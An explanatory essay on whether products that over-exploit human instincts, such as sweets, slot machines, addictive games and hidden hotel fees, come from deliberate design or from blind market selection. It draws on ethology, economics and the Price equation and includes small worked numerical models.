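# Deliberate Design and Blind Market Selection as Causes of Products That Exploit Human Instincts

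## What is product overshoot, and what are the rival explanations?

Product overshoot occurs when a product's appeal has risen past the point where more appeal benefits the user. Critics see it in sweets, slot machines and endless video feeds, arguing that people eat, play or watch more than is good for them and find it hard to stop. One explanation is that companies set out to profit from human instincts, with a fair idea of how those instincts work. The other is that companies try many versions of a product and keep whichever sells best, without anyone knowing or needing to know why it sells. Much of the evidence for each explanation fits the other just as well, but the two call for different remedies.

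### Supernormal stimuli

Both explanations start from an idea in the study of animal behaviour. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen presented dummies to animals to find out which features set off their instincts. One of his subjects was the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males court females swollen with eggs. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) reports that males courted a very crude model with a swollen belly more intensely than a real but dead female with a normal one. From many such tests, Tinbergen concluded that an instinctive response depends on only a few features of a situation, which he called "sign stimuli". The animal may see the other features clearly, but they have little effect on what it does.

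The stickleback model drew a stronger response than a real fish that lacked the key feature. An artificial object can also have more of the feature than anything in nature, which makes it a superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus. A superstimulus triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural thing the response evolved for. In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), the Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett recounts that songbirds in Tinbergen's experiments left their own pale blue, grey-dappled eggs to sit on bright blue plaster ones with black polka dots. The plaster eggs were so large that the birds kept sliding off.

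Tinbergen also found that the effects of sign stimuli add up. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and they respond best to a model that is dark, close by and fluttering. A white model that glided past without fluttering drew few chases, but painting it dark increased the response as much as making it flutter. Tinbergen thought human appetite worked in a similar way, since the sight of food, a lively companion or an attractive table can each increase it. If that is right, someone could strengthen a response by changing one feature at a time and keeping whatever helped, without a theory of how the features work together.

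Exaggeration does not always work, though, and the classic results are less clear than later accounts suggest. Writers often cite Tinbergen for the finding that herring gull chicks prefer to peck at a beak with a red patch, but in his original data a black patch got more pecks. He later attributed this to his mistake of presenting the red patch more often than the others, and adjusted the figures. When ten Cate and colleagues repeated the original procedure with replicas in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), red again did not get the most pecks. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, expecting the parents to bring more food. The parents did not bring more, and the males brought less. Finding an exaggeration that works therefore requires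 either someone who understands which ones will or a process that tries many and keeps those that do.

### Superstimuli that people build

Animals encounter supernormal stimuli mostly when an experimenter builds them, but Barrett argues that people build their own, "from candy to pornography". In her article *Supernormal Stimuli*, for The Scientist, she explains the danger as a mismatch between modern life and human instincts for food, sex and territory, which developed on the savannah and have not evolved fast enough to keep up. In the Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010), she says that not every superstimulus is a problem. Dolls and cartoon characters appeal to the human fondness for babyish faces, mostly harmlessly.

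Her most useful case for separating design from selection is the teddy bear, which she describes in Rorotoko's *Supernormal Stimuli* feature. Teddies made in the early 1900s looked like bears, with low foreheads and long snouts. Over the next hundred years, the foreheads grew and the snouts shrank until the toy had the proportions of an infant. Animal behaviourists jokingly wrote up this "evolution" and remarked that the changes were closer to "intelligent design". When researchers then offered children a choice, four-year-olds picked the bear with adult features almost two and a half times as often as the babyish one. Children aged six to eight preferred the babyish bear by three to one.

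The teddy bear had come to suit the people who buy it more than the youngest children who receive it. A toymaker who had studied infant faces could have produced this change, but so could one who only copied last year's best seller with small variations. Barrett writes that toy manufacturers are well aware of what is cute, which is surely true, but the fact that snouts changed over a century cannot show whether that awareness caused the change. On food she leans further towards design. In the words of the Harvard Gazette's *Getting to obesity's bottom line* (2007), manufacturers and advertisers "play to our Paleolithic instincts".

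### The overshoot curve

A simple model shows how appeal and benefit can part company. Let x stand for the appeal of a product, and suppose that sales rise in proportion to x. Suppose also that the user's benefit is

B(x) = x − x²/4.

The first term is the good that comes from a more appealing product, such as food that people enjoy or a game worth playing. The second is the harm from consuming too much, which starts small and grows increasingly fast. The slope of the benefit curve is 1 − x/2, so benefit peaks at x = 2 and then falls.

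| Appeal (x) | Sales, relative to x = 1 | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.25 |

Overshoot begins at x = 2. Between 2 and 4, the user is still better off with the product than without it, but by less than at 2. Past 4, the user would be better off without it. A seller who follows sales gets no warning at either point, because the middle column rises steadily throughout.

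The numbers are only illustrative. The model assumes that sales keep rising after benefit has peaked, which happens when customers choose products by their appeal and greater appeal no longer means greater benefit. If customers noticed the decline in benefit and stopped buying, sales would fall too, and overshoot would be slight or brief. How far a given product overshoots therefore depends on how its buyers behave, which has to be determined by observation.

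### A race with no villain

In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gave an early and widely read account of why sellers would overshoot. His first example is the candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food in the environment where human taste evolved. Taste was once a rough guide to healthy food. Now a manufacturer can make food that tastes good without being healthy, and has no equally strong incentive to make it healthy too, since "We can't taste healthfulness, after all."

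Yudkowsky then says this incentive seems to have a limit for a subscription video game, because players who lose their jobs cannot pay. A maker with no rivals might stop at a point where most players have fun and a few unlucky ones get hooked. With competition, if a game that is 5% more addictive can take 50% of a competitor's customers, every maker has reason to make its game more addictive, including the one that just lost customers. These percentages are illustrative guesses, but even 5% increases add up quickly. On the curve above, rivals who start at the user's best point, x = 2, and outdo one another by 5% each time will pass x = 4 on the fifteenth step.

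Firms in this account don't have to wish customers harm, and each may want only to keep the customers it has. The legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar had already made this argument about markets in 1999. Yet Yudkowsky also writes that tastiness has been "reverse-engineered", which implies deliberate design, and he dwells on the painstaking retouching that turns an ordinary woman into a billboard model. The essay contains both explanations and does not separate them, though the race at the center of its argument can occur through blind market selection alone.

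Readers objected to this in the comments. One had never bought *World of Warcraft* because it looked too addictive, and suggested that such games would lose sales if enough people did the same. Another pointed out that in economists' models, people who have the means of self-control can protect themselves well enough unless they overestimate their self-control. Whether the market punishes firms for addictive products therefore depends on whether buyers foresee the problem, since those who don't will reward the firms by buying. The essay cites some deaths among players who went days without rest, which Yudkowsky himself calls the exception, but it includes no measurement of how well ordinary buyers judge their own self-control.

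### Hidden hands and invisible hands

The philosopher Robert Nozick named the two kinds of explanation. As Wray (2000) quotes him in *Invisible Hands and the Success of Science*, an invisible-hand explanation takes something that looks like "the product of someone's intentional design" and shows that nobody's intentions brought it about. A hidden-hand explanation takes facts that look unconnected and finds a plan behind them. For example, a candy bar fits the human palate so exactly that it looks planned. An invisible-hand theorist would explain the fit by pointing out that thousands of less successful recipes have vanished from the shops. Sweets beside the till, cartoon animals on cereal boxes and slowly growing portions look like separate habits of the trade, but a hidden-hand theorist would explain them all by a single marketing strategy.

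Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, describes two processes that can produce a pattern without a plan. In a filtering process, something eliminates every item that does not fit. In an equilibrium process, each party adjusts to its neighbours, and their combined adjustments produce the pattern. Markets have both. Shops drop snacks that do not sell, and snack makers adjust their recipes to those of their competitors. Nozick also counts biological evolution as an invisible-hand explanation, and evolution has produced superstimuli without a designer. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* reports that young rockfish went for the fluorescent lures of the jellyfish *Olindias formosus* so aggressively that the researchers compared the reaction to those Tinbergen described.

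Even if exploitation can arise without a plan, a particular company may still have planned it. Design and market selection can also both explain the same case. Wray makes this point about science, arguing that a theory crediting its success to scientists' selfish rivalry leaves out the people who deliberately designed its institutions. Nozick mentions institutions whose founders set incentives to produce a pattern "invisible to those within the institution but not to its designers". Similarly, a chief executive who ties every team's bonus to hours of use may expect overshoot even though no team plans for it.

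### A/B tests

The clearest filter inside a modern company is the A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to see one of two variants of a page, message or feature, then compares a measured result between the groups. Because the assignment is random, the company can attribute a large enough difference to the variant. If 400 out of 10,000 users buy something after seeing a blue button, and 480 out of 10,000 do after seeing a green one, the company keeps the green button and tests it against the next idea.

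This procedure doesn't require anyone to know why green won. Tinbergen used the same method, and insisted that an experimenter must always compare the response to "Situation A" with the response to "Situation B". But after finding a winning dummy, he altered its features one by one until he knew which of them mattered. Even he could not always explain an effect. In 1948, nobody knew why herring gulls threw every red object out of their nests. A company, by contrast, can keep the variants that perform best without trying to learn why they do, which is blind selection.

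The purchases in the example are a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal. Over many tests, a company that records purchases but never asks how its customers are faring will move toward higher values in the sales column of the table above, with no record of the values in the benefit column.

### Aim, understanding and knowledge of harm

People who argue about such products often treat three separate questions as one: whether anyone aimed to profit from a weakness in the user, whether anyone understood how the product acts on that weakness, and whether anyone knew the product was doing harm. A company can answer yes to any one of these and no to the other two.

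A company can have exploitative intent, an understanding of why its product holds attention, or knowledge of the harm it does, without having the other two. The owner of a mobile game company might want to make money from players who cannot stop, and change colours and sounds at random until playing time goes up. He has exploitative intent, but he has no idea why the last change worked and believes that a few lost evenings hurt nobody. The company might instead employ a designer who knows exactly how unpredictable rewards hold attention, and who uses them to keep patients doing dull physiotherapy exercises. She understands the mechanism, but her aim is to help the patients recover, and she never hears that some of them have injured themselves by training too much. Or a survey might reveal that players of the newest version sleep an hour less, an effect that nobody at the company wanted or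 can explain. If the company keeps that version anyway, it is practising selection with knowledge.

The philosopher Emma Tieffenbach uses the example of a doctor to distinguish foreseeing an outcome from aiming at it. The doctor may act in a way she knows will lead to a patient's death without intending to kill. Most accounts of the invisible hand require that people not have the outcome in mind at all. Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, finds this too strict. She first allows people to foresee the outcome, as long as it is not their reason for acting. She ultimately allows them even to aim at it, provided they see their actions as separate ones that add up, not as something they do together. By her standard, a company that keeps a winning product it knows is harmful can still be part of an invisible-hand process, as long as it and its rivals are not acting jointly. Calling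 the process an invisible hand explains how the harm came about but does not clear the company of blame.

People can also achieve their aims by accident. Tieffenbach retells La Fontaine's fable of the lazy sons whose father tells them of treasure buried in his land. They dig everywhere and find nothing, but grow rich because the digging has made the soil fertile. They get the wealth they wanted, but not in the way they planned. A game company might likewise try to hook players with its cliffhangers and succeed because of the sound of the coins. A memo about the cliffhangers would prove that the company meant to hook players, but it wouldn't show what made the game so hard to put down.

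### What depends on the answer

If overshoot comes from plans, exposing and punishing the planners should reduce it. But if it comes from selection, a company can dismiss the planner and the next round of tests may turn up the same feature. Prevention then has to change what variants compete on, by measuring the user's benefit or making harm expensive. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues express a related fear about economies that need fewer and fewer people to run them. Some remedies work under either explanation, such as Barrett's suggestions to tax or even ban junk food and to teach people to recognise superstimuli. Yudkowsky is less hopeful about regulators, because their careers reward them for attending to spectacular, newsworthy failures, and tempting products that do slow, low-grade damage rarely make the news.

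Blame depends on what managers intended and what they knew. A manager who looked for a weakness in her customers is to blame in a way that a manager who only kept the best-performing button is not. The second manager can plead ignorance only until somebody shows her what the button does. After that, when the company learned of the harm may matter more than who designed the feature.

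## How can a market favour exploitation that nobody intends?

A market can produce overshoot through ordinary business decisions, even if nobody knows what the product does to its users. Imagine a town with a dozen cracker bakers whose recipes differ, mostly by accident. One baker tends to add more salt, and another has changed flour supplier. Customers finish the saltier crackers sooner and come back for more, so the grocer gives these crackers more shelf space and drops the slowest seller. The other bakers copy the leader imperfectly, some of their crackers come out saltier than the original, and the cycle repeats.

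The saltier crackers spread even if the leading baker credits her success to the new box, because the grocer reorders whatever sold and her rivals copy the whole cracker, salt included. The advantage can be small. If the saltier crackers start with a tenth of the market, and their sales grow by 10% a season relative to the rest, they will have half the market after 23 seasons and about nine-tenths after 46. The town's bakers, grocers and customers together make up an optimizer, a process that repeatedly moves towards variants with a higher score, which in this case is sales.

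### Where the climb stops

The same process would also spread harmless improvements, such as a cracker that stays crisp for longer. It works only if variants differ in ways that buyers respond to, copies preserve those differences, and tastes stay stable long enough for the better-selling variants to spread. Overshoot also requires a gap between what buyers choose and what is good for them.

How far the product overshoots depends on the size of that departure. On the overshoot curve introduced earlier, a product with appeal x gives its user a benefit of x − x²/4, which peaks at x = 2. Suppose that buyers give a weight w to appeal and the remaining 1 − w to their own benefit. Sales then follow

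S(x) = wx + (1 − w)(x − x²/4) = x − (1 − w)x²/4.

The slope of this curve is 1 − (1 − w)x/2, so sales peak at x = 2/(1 − w).

| Weight on appeal (w) | Appeal at which sales peak | Benefit to the user at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/5 | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3/5 | 5 | −1.25 |

If buyers consider only their benefit, the market settles on the product that is best for them. If appeal sways them slightly, it settles on a slightly worse one, and if appeal counts for half of their choice, the product does them no good. At w = 1, which the earlier table assumed, sales never peak. The weights are invented, but they show that blind selection isn't harmful in itself. It gives people more of whatever they respond to, which harms them when that differs from what benefits them.

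### Profit without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian made the general argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He was challenging the textbook assumption that firms maximise their profits, not thinking about exploitation. Managers cannot choose the most profitable action, he pointed out, when every action has a range of possible outcomes and nobody knows which one will occur. But firms that make a profit still survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasoning or motives behind their decisions.

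Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving, and an observer might call their drivers wise. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, the traffic pattern changes, although no driver has changed route. In Alchian's phrase, the environment has "adopted" such survivors, even though they look as if they had adapted to it.

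The same example can explain unintended exploitation if the petrol is replaced by a weakness in customers. Firms whose habits happen to exploit the weakness survive, and the rest run out of money. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so it can survive without exploiting the weakness especially well. Alchian compares the market to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing.

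Alchian also explains where new variants come from. Managers who don't know what will work copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Their copies are imperfect, and sometimes a firm succeeds because of a copying mistake, which others then copy. Alchian likens imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection. He acknowledges that real firms do plan, but argues that foresight and motive are sufficient, not necessary, to produce successful behaviour.

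Two of his other examples show the limits of the process. The French mathematician Émile Borel imagined two million Parisians pairing off to toss coins, with each pair playing until the loser of the first toss draws level. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company's long lead may therefore be due to luck, and a best-selling product may have many features that do nothing for its sales. The other example is a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can reach the top of one rock by always moving upwards, but it might have to climb down first to reach the top of the mound. Likewise, small changes made without foresight should easily make a salty cracker saltier but should rarely lead to a wholly different kind of snack.

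### Acting as if they knew

Some economists used this sort of reasoning to defend markets. Milton Friedman argued that people in business behave as if they were maximising profit, just as an expert billiards player behaves as if he knew the physics of the table. The legal scholars Hanson and Kysar used the same reasoning against markets, arguing that if competition can make firms act as if they understood economics, it can also make them act as if they understood the psychology of their customers' mistakes.

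Hanson and Kysar (1999), in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, start from experiments in which the wording and presentation of information changed people's judgements of risk. Customers will pay more for a product that seems less risky, so a firm whose label or advertisement happens to make its product seem safer will gain on its rivals, who must follow or fall behind. They conclude that, in the end, "manufacturers will behave as if they know the behavioral literature and then some". They expect this to happen "[w]hether by design or not", and even with biases that psychologists have yet to discover. They attribute it to the "hidden hand" of the market, which in Nozick's terms would be an invisible hand.

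Some of their best evidence that such effects can occur by accident comes from people who were trying to achieve the opposite. The psychologists Neil Weinstein and William Klein studied health messages meant to make people more realistic about their own risks. A list of worst-case risk factors made readers more optimistic, because it invited them to compare themselves with someone unusually reckless. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found that child-proof caps on medicines had not reduced poisonings as expected, and argued that parents had grown less careful because they relied on the caps. A manufacturer could also produce such effects by accident, but unlike a health campaigner who notices the mistake, it would have no reason to correct them, because it would see only that sales had risen.

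A product can also fail for reasons that its maker doesn't know. The blog post *Hanson and Kysar—Market Manipulation* (2022) quotes a case from Hanson and Kysar's companion article, about a cleaner and more efficient alternative to cockroach spray that sold badly in the rural American South. Researchers asked a group of women there to draw cockroaches and describe their feelings about them. All the women drew males, and the researchers concluded that spraying the insects and watching them squirm let the women vent their hostility towards men. The interpretation may be wrong, but the spray had outsold the alternative before anyone offered an explanation.

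Critics of this psychology had said that the biases were rare or appeared mainly in laboratories. Hanson and Kysar reply that sellers control the setting of a sale much as experimenters control a laboratory, and have more money at stake. A bias that seldom matters in daily life can matter a great deal at a car dealer's, where an expensive stereo looks cheap next to the price of the car. This answers the point about rarity well, but it does not show that manipulation is inevitable, as they claim. An incentive to exploit a bias does not guarantee that a variant which exploits it will appear, or that buyers will respond strongly enough for it to spread. Their article leads up to a case for holding manufacturers liable for the harm their products do, but most of the sales tactics it lists are things that firms might try, and they say themselves that these are not strong predictions.

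### Exploiters who can be replaced

The Nobel laureates George Akerlof and Robert Shiller brought the argument to a wide audience in their book *Phishing for Phools*. They use "phish" to mean getting people to do something that serves the phisher's interests but not their own, and "phool" to mean anyone who falls for it. In an excerpt titled *Nobel Laureate Economists Say Free Market Competition Rewards Deception and Manipulation*, they write that most people in business play by the rules and just want to make a good living, but that managers who refrain from exploiting customers' weaknesses "tend to be replaced by others with fewer moral qualms". In this account, selection acts on managers and firms as well as on products.

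One example is the slot machine, which began as a harmless invention. In the 1890s the term meant any machine with a coin-operated lock, and such machines sold chewing gum, cigars and a quick look at the city directory. Before long, some offered a gamble instead. One early model paid its winners in fruit candy. By 1899 the Los Angeles Times was reporting crowds around the machines in almost every saloon, from morning to night. The inventor of the coin lock need not have foreseen this. It was enough that several people tried different uses for the lock and that one use kept customers putting in coins.

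Another example is Cinnabon, a chain that attracts customers with the smell of its cinnamon rolls. In a passage quoted in a review at Econlib, Akerlof and Shiller write that if its founders hadn't had the idea, somebody else would have had a similar one sooner or later. This claim differs from Alchian's because his travellers don't know where the petrol is, whereas Cinnabon's founders could have known exactly what they were doing. Akerlof and Shiller also write that large food companies commission laboratories to calculate the "bliss points" at which people most crave sugar, salt and fat. On their account, people often do design the products, which can explain why this particular cinnamon roll exists. But no particular designer is necessary, because market selection would have led to something like it anyway.

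Firms are "bound to" exploit people only if competition is tight. If it is not, an owner who is content with a modest profit can show some restraint, because by Alchian's reasoning a firm survives as long as it makes a profit, even if it could have made a larger one. The pressure on firms does not depend on selfish owners, since a generous owner whose sales collapse will also go out of business. A critical review from the Independent Institute objects that the book assumes selfishness where economics does not, since people may want money to help others, as Mother Teresa did when she spent her Nobel Prize money on a leprosarium.

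Akerlof and Shiller describe the gap between choice and benefit as a conflict between two sets of tastes. According to The New York Review of Books, the first set would make people's lives better, while the second, the "monkey-on-the-shoulder" tastes, determines what they actually choose. The weight w in the model above is one way to express how often the second set prevails. The reviewer finds the central idea of their book vague, however, and asks how anyone would test it. People may know that ice cream is unhealthy and enjoy it enough to think it worthwhile. Akerlof and Shiller answer by pointing to outcomes that nobody could want, such as lying awake over unpaid bills. That works well for ruined gamblers but less well for someone who has a cinnamon roll on Saturdays. Without a measure of benefit that is independent of what people buy, nobody can disprove the claim that a popular product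 is exploitative.

### The missing loop

A further objection to all three arguments is that the profit from a harmful feature does not by itself explain why the feature exists. Some people explain blood feuds by saying that they keep the population at a sustainable level. The social theorist Jon Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, replies that even if feuds have this effect, it could be an accident. A cause has to come before its effect, so the consequences of a practice can explain it only if they feed back and make the practice more likely in future. A baby may first cry because it is in pain. If crying brings its parents, it may cry more often, and then the parents' attention helps to explain the crying.

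To explain something by its benefit, people need evidence that the benefit feeds back to cause it, but they often offer evidence only of the benefit. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004), a set of seminar notes, a student brings up the claim that children who eat breakfast do better at school. The instructor answers that the claim, even if true, wouldn't explain why children eat breakfast. That would require showing that doing well at school leads children to eat it. Similarly, a study proving that salt sells crackers would not prove that crackers are salty for that reason, since bakers might have added the salt as a preservative.

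Markets can supply the loop. Elster describes firms that don't try to maximise anything and keep to their routines as long as profits are satisfactory. When profits fall too low, they look for something slightly different to do or copy a successful rival. If every firm also invests a fixed share of its profits in expansion, firms that find a better routine by luck will grow, and the routine will spread. The Wisconsin notes quote an earlier essay in which Elster said there could be "no objection" to explaining market behaviour by this kind of selection. The instructor adds that a feature can spread without anyone having chosen it for profit.

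Customers can deliberately complete the feedback loop without understanding what they are selecting. Elster's example is the Norwegian minister and sociologist Eilert Sundt, who learned of Darwin's theory on a visit to England in 1862 and applied it to boats. Sundt wrote that even a skilled boatbuilder never makes two boats exactly alike. Sailors notice which one handles better and recommend it as the model for the next. Over time, this selection among the builders' small errors can produce an excellent boat. A/B tests work much like this, except that the company usually makes the variants on purpose. They also leave unusually good evidence of the loop, because the company's records can show which variants it tried, how each scored and which it kept. The equivalent evidence for Barrett's teddy bears would be order books showing that shops restocked the snub-nosed bears because those had sold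 better.

Elster accepts the logic but doubts that market selection explains much about modern firms. It works only if bad performers disappear faster than conditions change, and conditions now change quickly. He adds that showing that competition improves firms somewhat falls far short of showing that they behave as if they were maximising. These objections are a serious problem for Hanson and Kysar, who predict that manufacturers will manipulate customers in whatever way brings the most profit. The objections matter less for the cracker bakers, because the bakers copy one another within a season or two, so none of them has to go bankrupt for the salt to spread, and their crackers only have to end up saltier than before. The human liking for salt, to which the crackers are adapting, also changes far more slowly than the oil prices and exchange rates Elster has in mind.

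### Improvement without understanding

Two experiments have tested whether selection can improve something that nobody involved understands. In DarwinTunes, which Robert MacCallum and colleagues reported in 2012, a computer generated 100 eight-second sound loops from random instructions. Visitors to a website rated the loops on a five-point scale. Each time they had rated twenty, the program discarded the ten they liked least and bred new loops from the other ten, mixing the parents' instructions and adding random mutations. Over 2,513 generations, 6,931 people took part. None of them composed anything, yet the loops soon changed from noise into recognisable music with pleasant chords and rhythms.

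The improvement later slowed, which the researchers attributed mostly to inheritance. As the loops became more elaborate, their offspring were less likely to keep whatever had made the parents attractive. The article *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* also reports the criticism that real music changes more through the guided efforts of musicians than through random mutation. DarwinTunes therefore shows that an audience's choices are enough to produce pleasing music from random variation, but not that the music industry works this way, and the people who make the variants in that industry have ideas about what audiences like.

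The other experiment gave people a good chance to understand what they were improving. In a 2019 study by Maxime Derex and colleagues, participants tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre sloping track by sliding a weight on each of its four spokes towards the rim or the hub. They worked in chains of five, with fourteen chains in each version of the experiment. Each person had five attempts, then passed their last two arrangements and the speeds to the next person. The wheels got steadily faster along the chain. But when the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would roll faster, the later members of a chain did no better than the first, even though they had better wheels.

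In a second version, participants could write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. This made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved. The wheel's speed depends on both how close the weights are to the hub and how they are balanced around it, but most participants' theories dealt with only one of the two. Those who inherited such a theory tried a narrower range of arrangements. A company's written account of why its product succeeds could be wrong in the same way while the product keeps improving.

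The participants in the wheel experiment knew their goal and could measure their progress towards it, but they did not understand how the wheel worked. Neither experiment could have detected harm. The wheel had no customers, and DarwinTunes used how much people liked its loops both to select them and to judge the results, without checking for harms such as staying up too late to listen. A test of overshoot would have to keep the variants that people choose and separately measure how those people fare.

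### Whether rivals rescue the customer

Some people who see markets as evolutionary don't expect them to exploit people. The chapter *Nudging in an Evolving Marketplace*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that sellers must satisfy customers' preferences or fail, so the practices that survive competition should tend to "compensate for, limit, or otherwise reduce the incidence of bias". It looks for evidence of this in consumer financial products. The argument makes some sense, because if a product leaves people worse off, a rival can gain by telling them so and offering a better one.

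It works best when customers can find out for themselves. Hanson and Kysar quote the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who said that people learn from their mistakes only if they get accurate and immediate feedback. A cracker that causes stomach ache within the hour will not last long in the shops. Weight gain is much harder to learn from. Akerlof and Shiller cite a study of more than 120,000 people, mostly nurses, who gained an average of 3.35 pounds every four years. Statistically, potato chips accounted for 1.69 pounds of this, more than any other food they mention, though this association does not prove that the chips caused the gain. A gain of 3.35 pounds in four years is about a quarter of an ounce a week, which is too little to notice on bathroom scales, let alone trace to a particular snack.

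Outsiders can't easily correct such mistakes by trading on them, either. An investor who thinks other people are paying too much for a share can sometimes profit by betting against them, which pushes the price back down. Hanson and Kysar, drawing on work by the economists Thomas Russell and Richard Thaler, note that ordinary goods offer few such opportunities. Someone who thinks a neighbour buys too many chips, for example, can't profit by betting against the purchase. A rival firm could still try to win customers by educating them, but the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006 that this can fail even when education is cheap and effective.

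Their model concerns products with hidden extra charges, such as printers with expensive ink. Suppose it costs a hotel $100 to provide a room with parking. The hotel advertises only the price of the room and then charges $40 for parking, at no further cost to itself. Guests who don't think about parking until they arrive pay the charge. Those who know about it park elsewhere, which takes time and trouble worth $10 to them. Competition between hotels pushes the advertised price below $100 until the parking money just covers the gap. If 60% of guests are unaware of the charge, the room will be priced at $100 − 0.6 × $40 = $76.

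Now an honest rival opens. It charges $100 with parking included and warns everyone about its competitors' fees.

| | 60% of guests unaware | 20% of guests unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised room price with hidden parking fee | $76 | $92 |
| Total cost to an unaware guest | $116 | $132 |
| Total cost to an aware guest | $86 | $102 |
| Honest rival's price | $100 | $100 |

When 60% of guests are unaware of the hidden fee, a guest who believes the honest hotel's warning saves money by booking the $76 room at a hotel with hidden fees and parking down the road. The honest hotel has then paid for advertising that teaches guests how to get a better deal from its competitors. When only 20% are unaware, the educated guest does better at the honest hotel. In general, if a share α of guests is unaware, the hidden charge is p and avoiding it costs e, an aware guest pays 100 − αp + e at a hotel with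 hidden fees. This is less than the honest hotel's $100 whenever α is greater than e/p, which here is 25%. The honest hotel therefore gains from its warning only when most guests already know about the fee and the warning is least needed.

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, hotels with hidden fees don't earn unusually high profits. Competition forces them to use the money from unaware guests to lower room prices, which benefits the guests who are aware of the fees. Ordinary profits are therefore no sign that an industry treats its customers well. But the hotels in the model hide their fees on purpose, so the model explains how exploitation can survive competition, not how it could begin without a plan. Explaining that requires something like Alchian's argument. Hotels that charged separately for parking, for whatever reason, could have advertised cheaper rooms, and others would have copied them.

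With products that work on appetite, too, a rival gains by educating customers only if they then prefer to buy from that rival. A chocolate maker who convinces people that they eat too much chocolate will probably sell less of it, and so will other chocolate makers. A fruit seller has more to gain from the same message, but customers who hear it may eat less or buy their fruit elsewhere.

Sometimes customers already know what a more honest seller would tell them, but can't act on it. Akerlof and Shiller retell the story of Mollie, a hotel reservationist in Las Vegas whom the anthropologist Natasha Schüll met at Gamblers Anonymous. Mollie knew that she would lose at the slot machines, but she kept playing until her money was gone. Unlike the aware guests in Gabaix and Laibson's model, who can park down the road, she could not use what she knew to protect herself.

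## How can the effects of design and of selection be told apart?

Design and selection can act on the same product. A snack maker changes her recipe on purpose, and shoppers then buy more of some recipes than others. If the snacks in a shop get sweeter over the years, part of the change may come from the makers and part from the shoppers. Biologists face a similar problem when a species changes. In the early 1970s, the population geneticist George Price published an equation that divides such a change into two parts.

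### The Price equation

For a group of competing products, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z stands for a measurable feature of each product, such as its sweetness, and w for the product's success, such as next year's sales divided by this year's. A bar marks an average and Δ marks a change, so the left-hand side is the change in the average sweetness of the snacks people buy. On the right, Cov(w, z) is the covariance of success and sweetness, which is positive when sales of sweeter products tend to grow faster than sales of the others. The first term is the change that comes from some products doing better than others, and it would occur even if no maker changed a recipe. The second term is the average change in sweetness within each product, weighted by the product's success.

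Suppose three snacks with sweetness 10, 12 and 14 sell equally well this year. Next year their sales are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times this year's, so the average ratio, w̄, is 1.

| Sweetness | Relative sales | Distance from average sweetness × distance from average sales |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | (−2) × (−0.2) = 0.4 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |

The last column averages about 0.27, which is how much selection adds to the average sweetness. If each maker also made its snack sweeter by 0.5, the second term would be 0.5 and the total change about 0.77, of which selection accounts for 35%. Calculating the new average directly gives the same total change, since (0.8 × 10.5 + 1.0 × 12.5 + 1.2 × 14.5)/3 is 12.77, up from 12.

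Economists use the same arithmetic on real industries. Andersen, in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, calls the two terms the selection effect and the innovation effect. Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, report that when researchers divide up changes in productivity this way, selection between firms often accounts for a fairly small share. They suspect that this is partly because a whole firm is too large a unit to count. They also think that managers change what they do in response to competition, so selection acts indirectly through managers' decisions.

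A positive first term does not prove that sweetness sold the snacks. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* points out that a feature and success may share a common cause. For example, the company with the sweetest snack might also be the richest, with the most money for both sugar and advertising. The result also depends on how researchers define success, and *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), which applies the equation to simulated societies, notes that definitions of cultural fitness conflict. A snack that sells badly but that every rival copies counts as successful if researchers measure imitation, but not if they measure sales.

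### Selection one level down

The second term includes every change within a product, however it came about, so it doesn't measure design alone. Suppose that none of the three makers knew whether people wanted more sugar. Each tried two new recipes, one 0.5 less sweet than the old one and one 0.5 sweeter, and kept the better seller, which was the sweeter recipe in all three cases. The two new recipes were on average as sweet as the old one, so the whole increase of 0.5 in the second term came from selection inside each company, when it discarded the recipe that sold less.

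Some cases combine design and selection. In an A/B test, a maker might compare the old recipe with one that is 0.5 sweeter. The two recipes average 0.25 sweeter than the old one, and that increase comes from the maker's design. If the sweeter recipe wins, keeping it adds the other 0.25 through selection.

| How each maker arrived at +0.5 | Selection between makers | Selection inside makers | Change already present in the recipes tried | Share due to selection |
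|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a sweeter recipe and sold it | 0.27 | 0 | 0.50 | 35% |
| Tested the old recipe against +0.5 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 67% |
| Tested −0.5 against +0.5 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |

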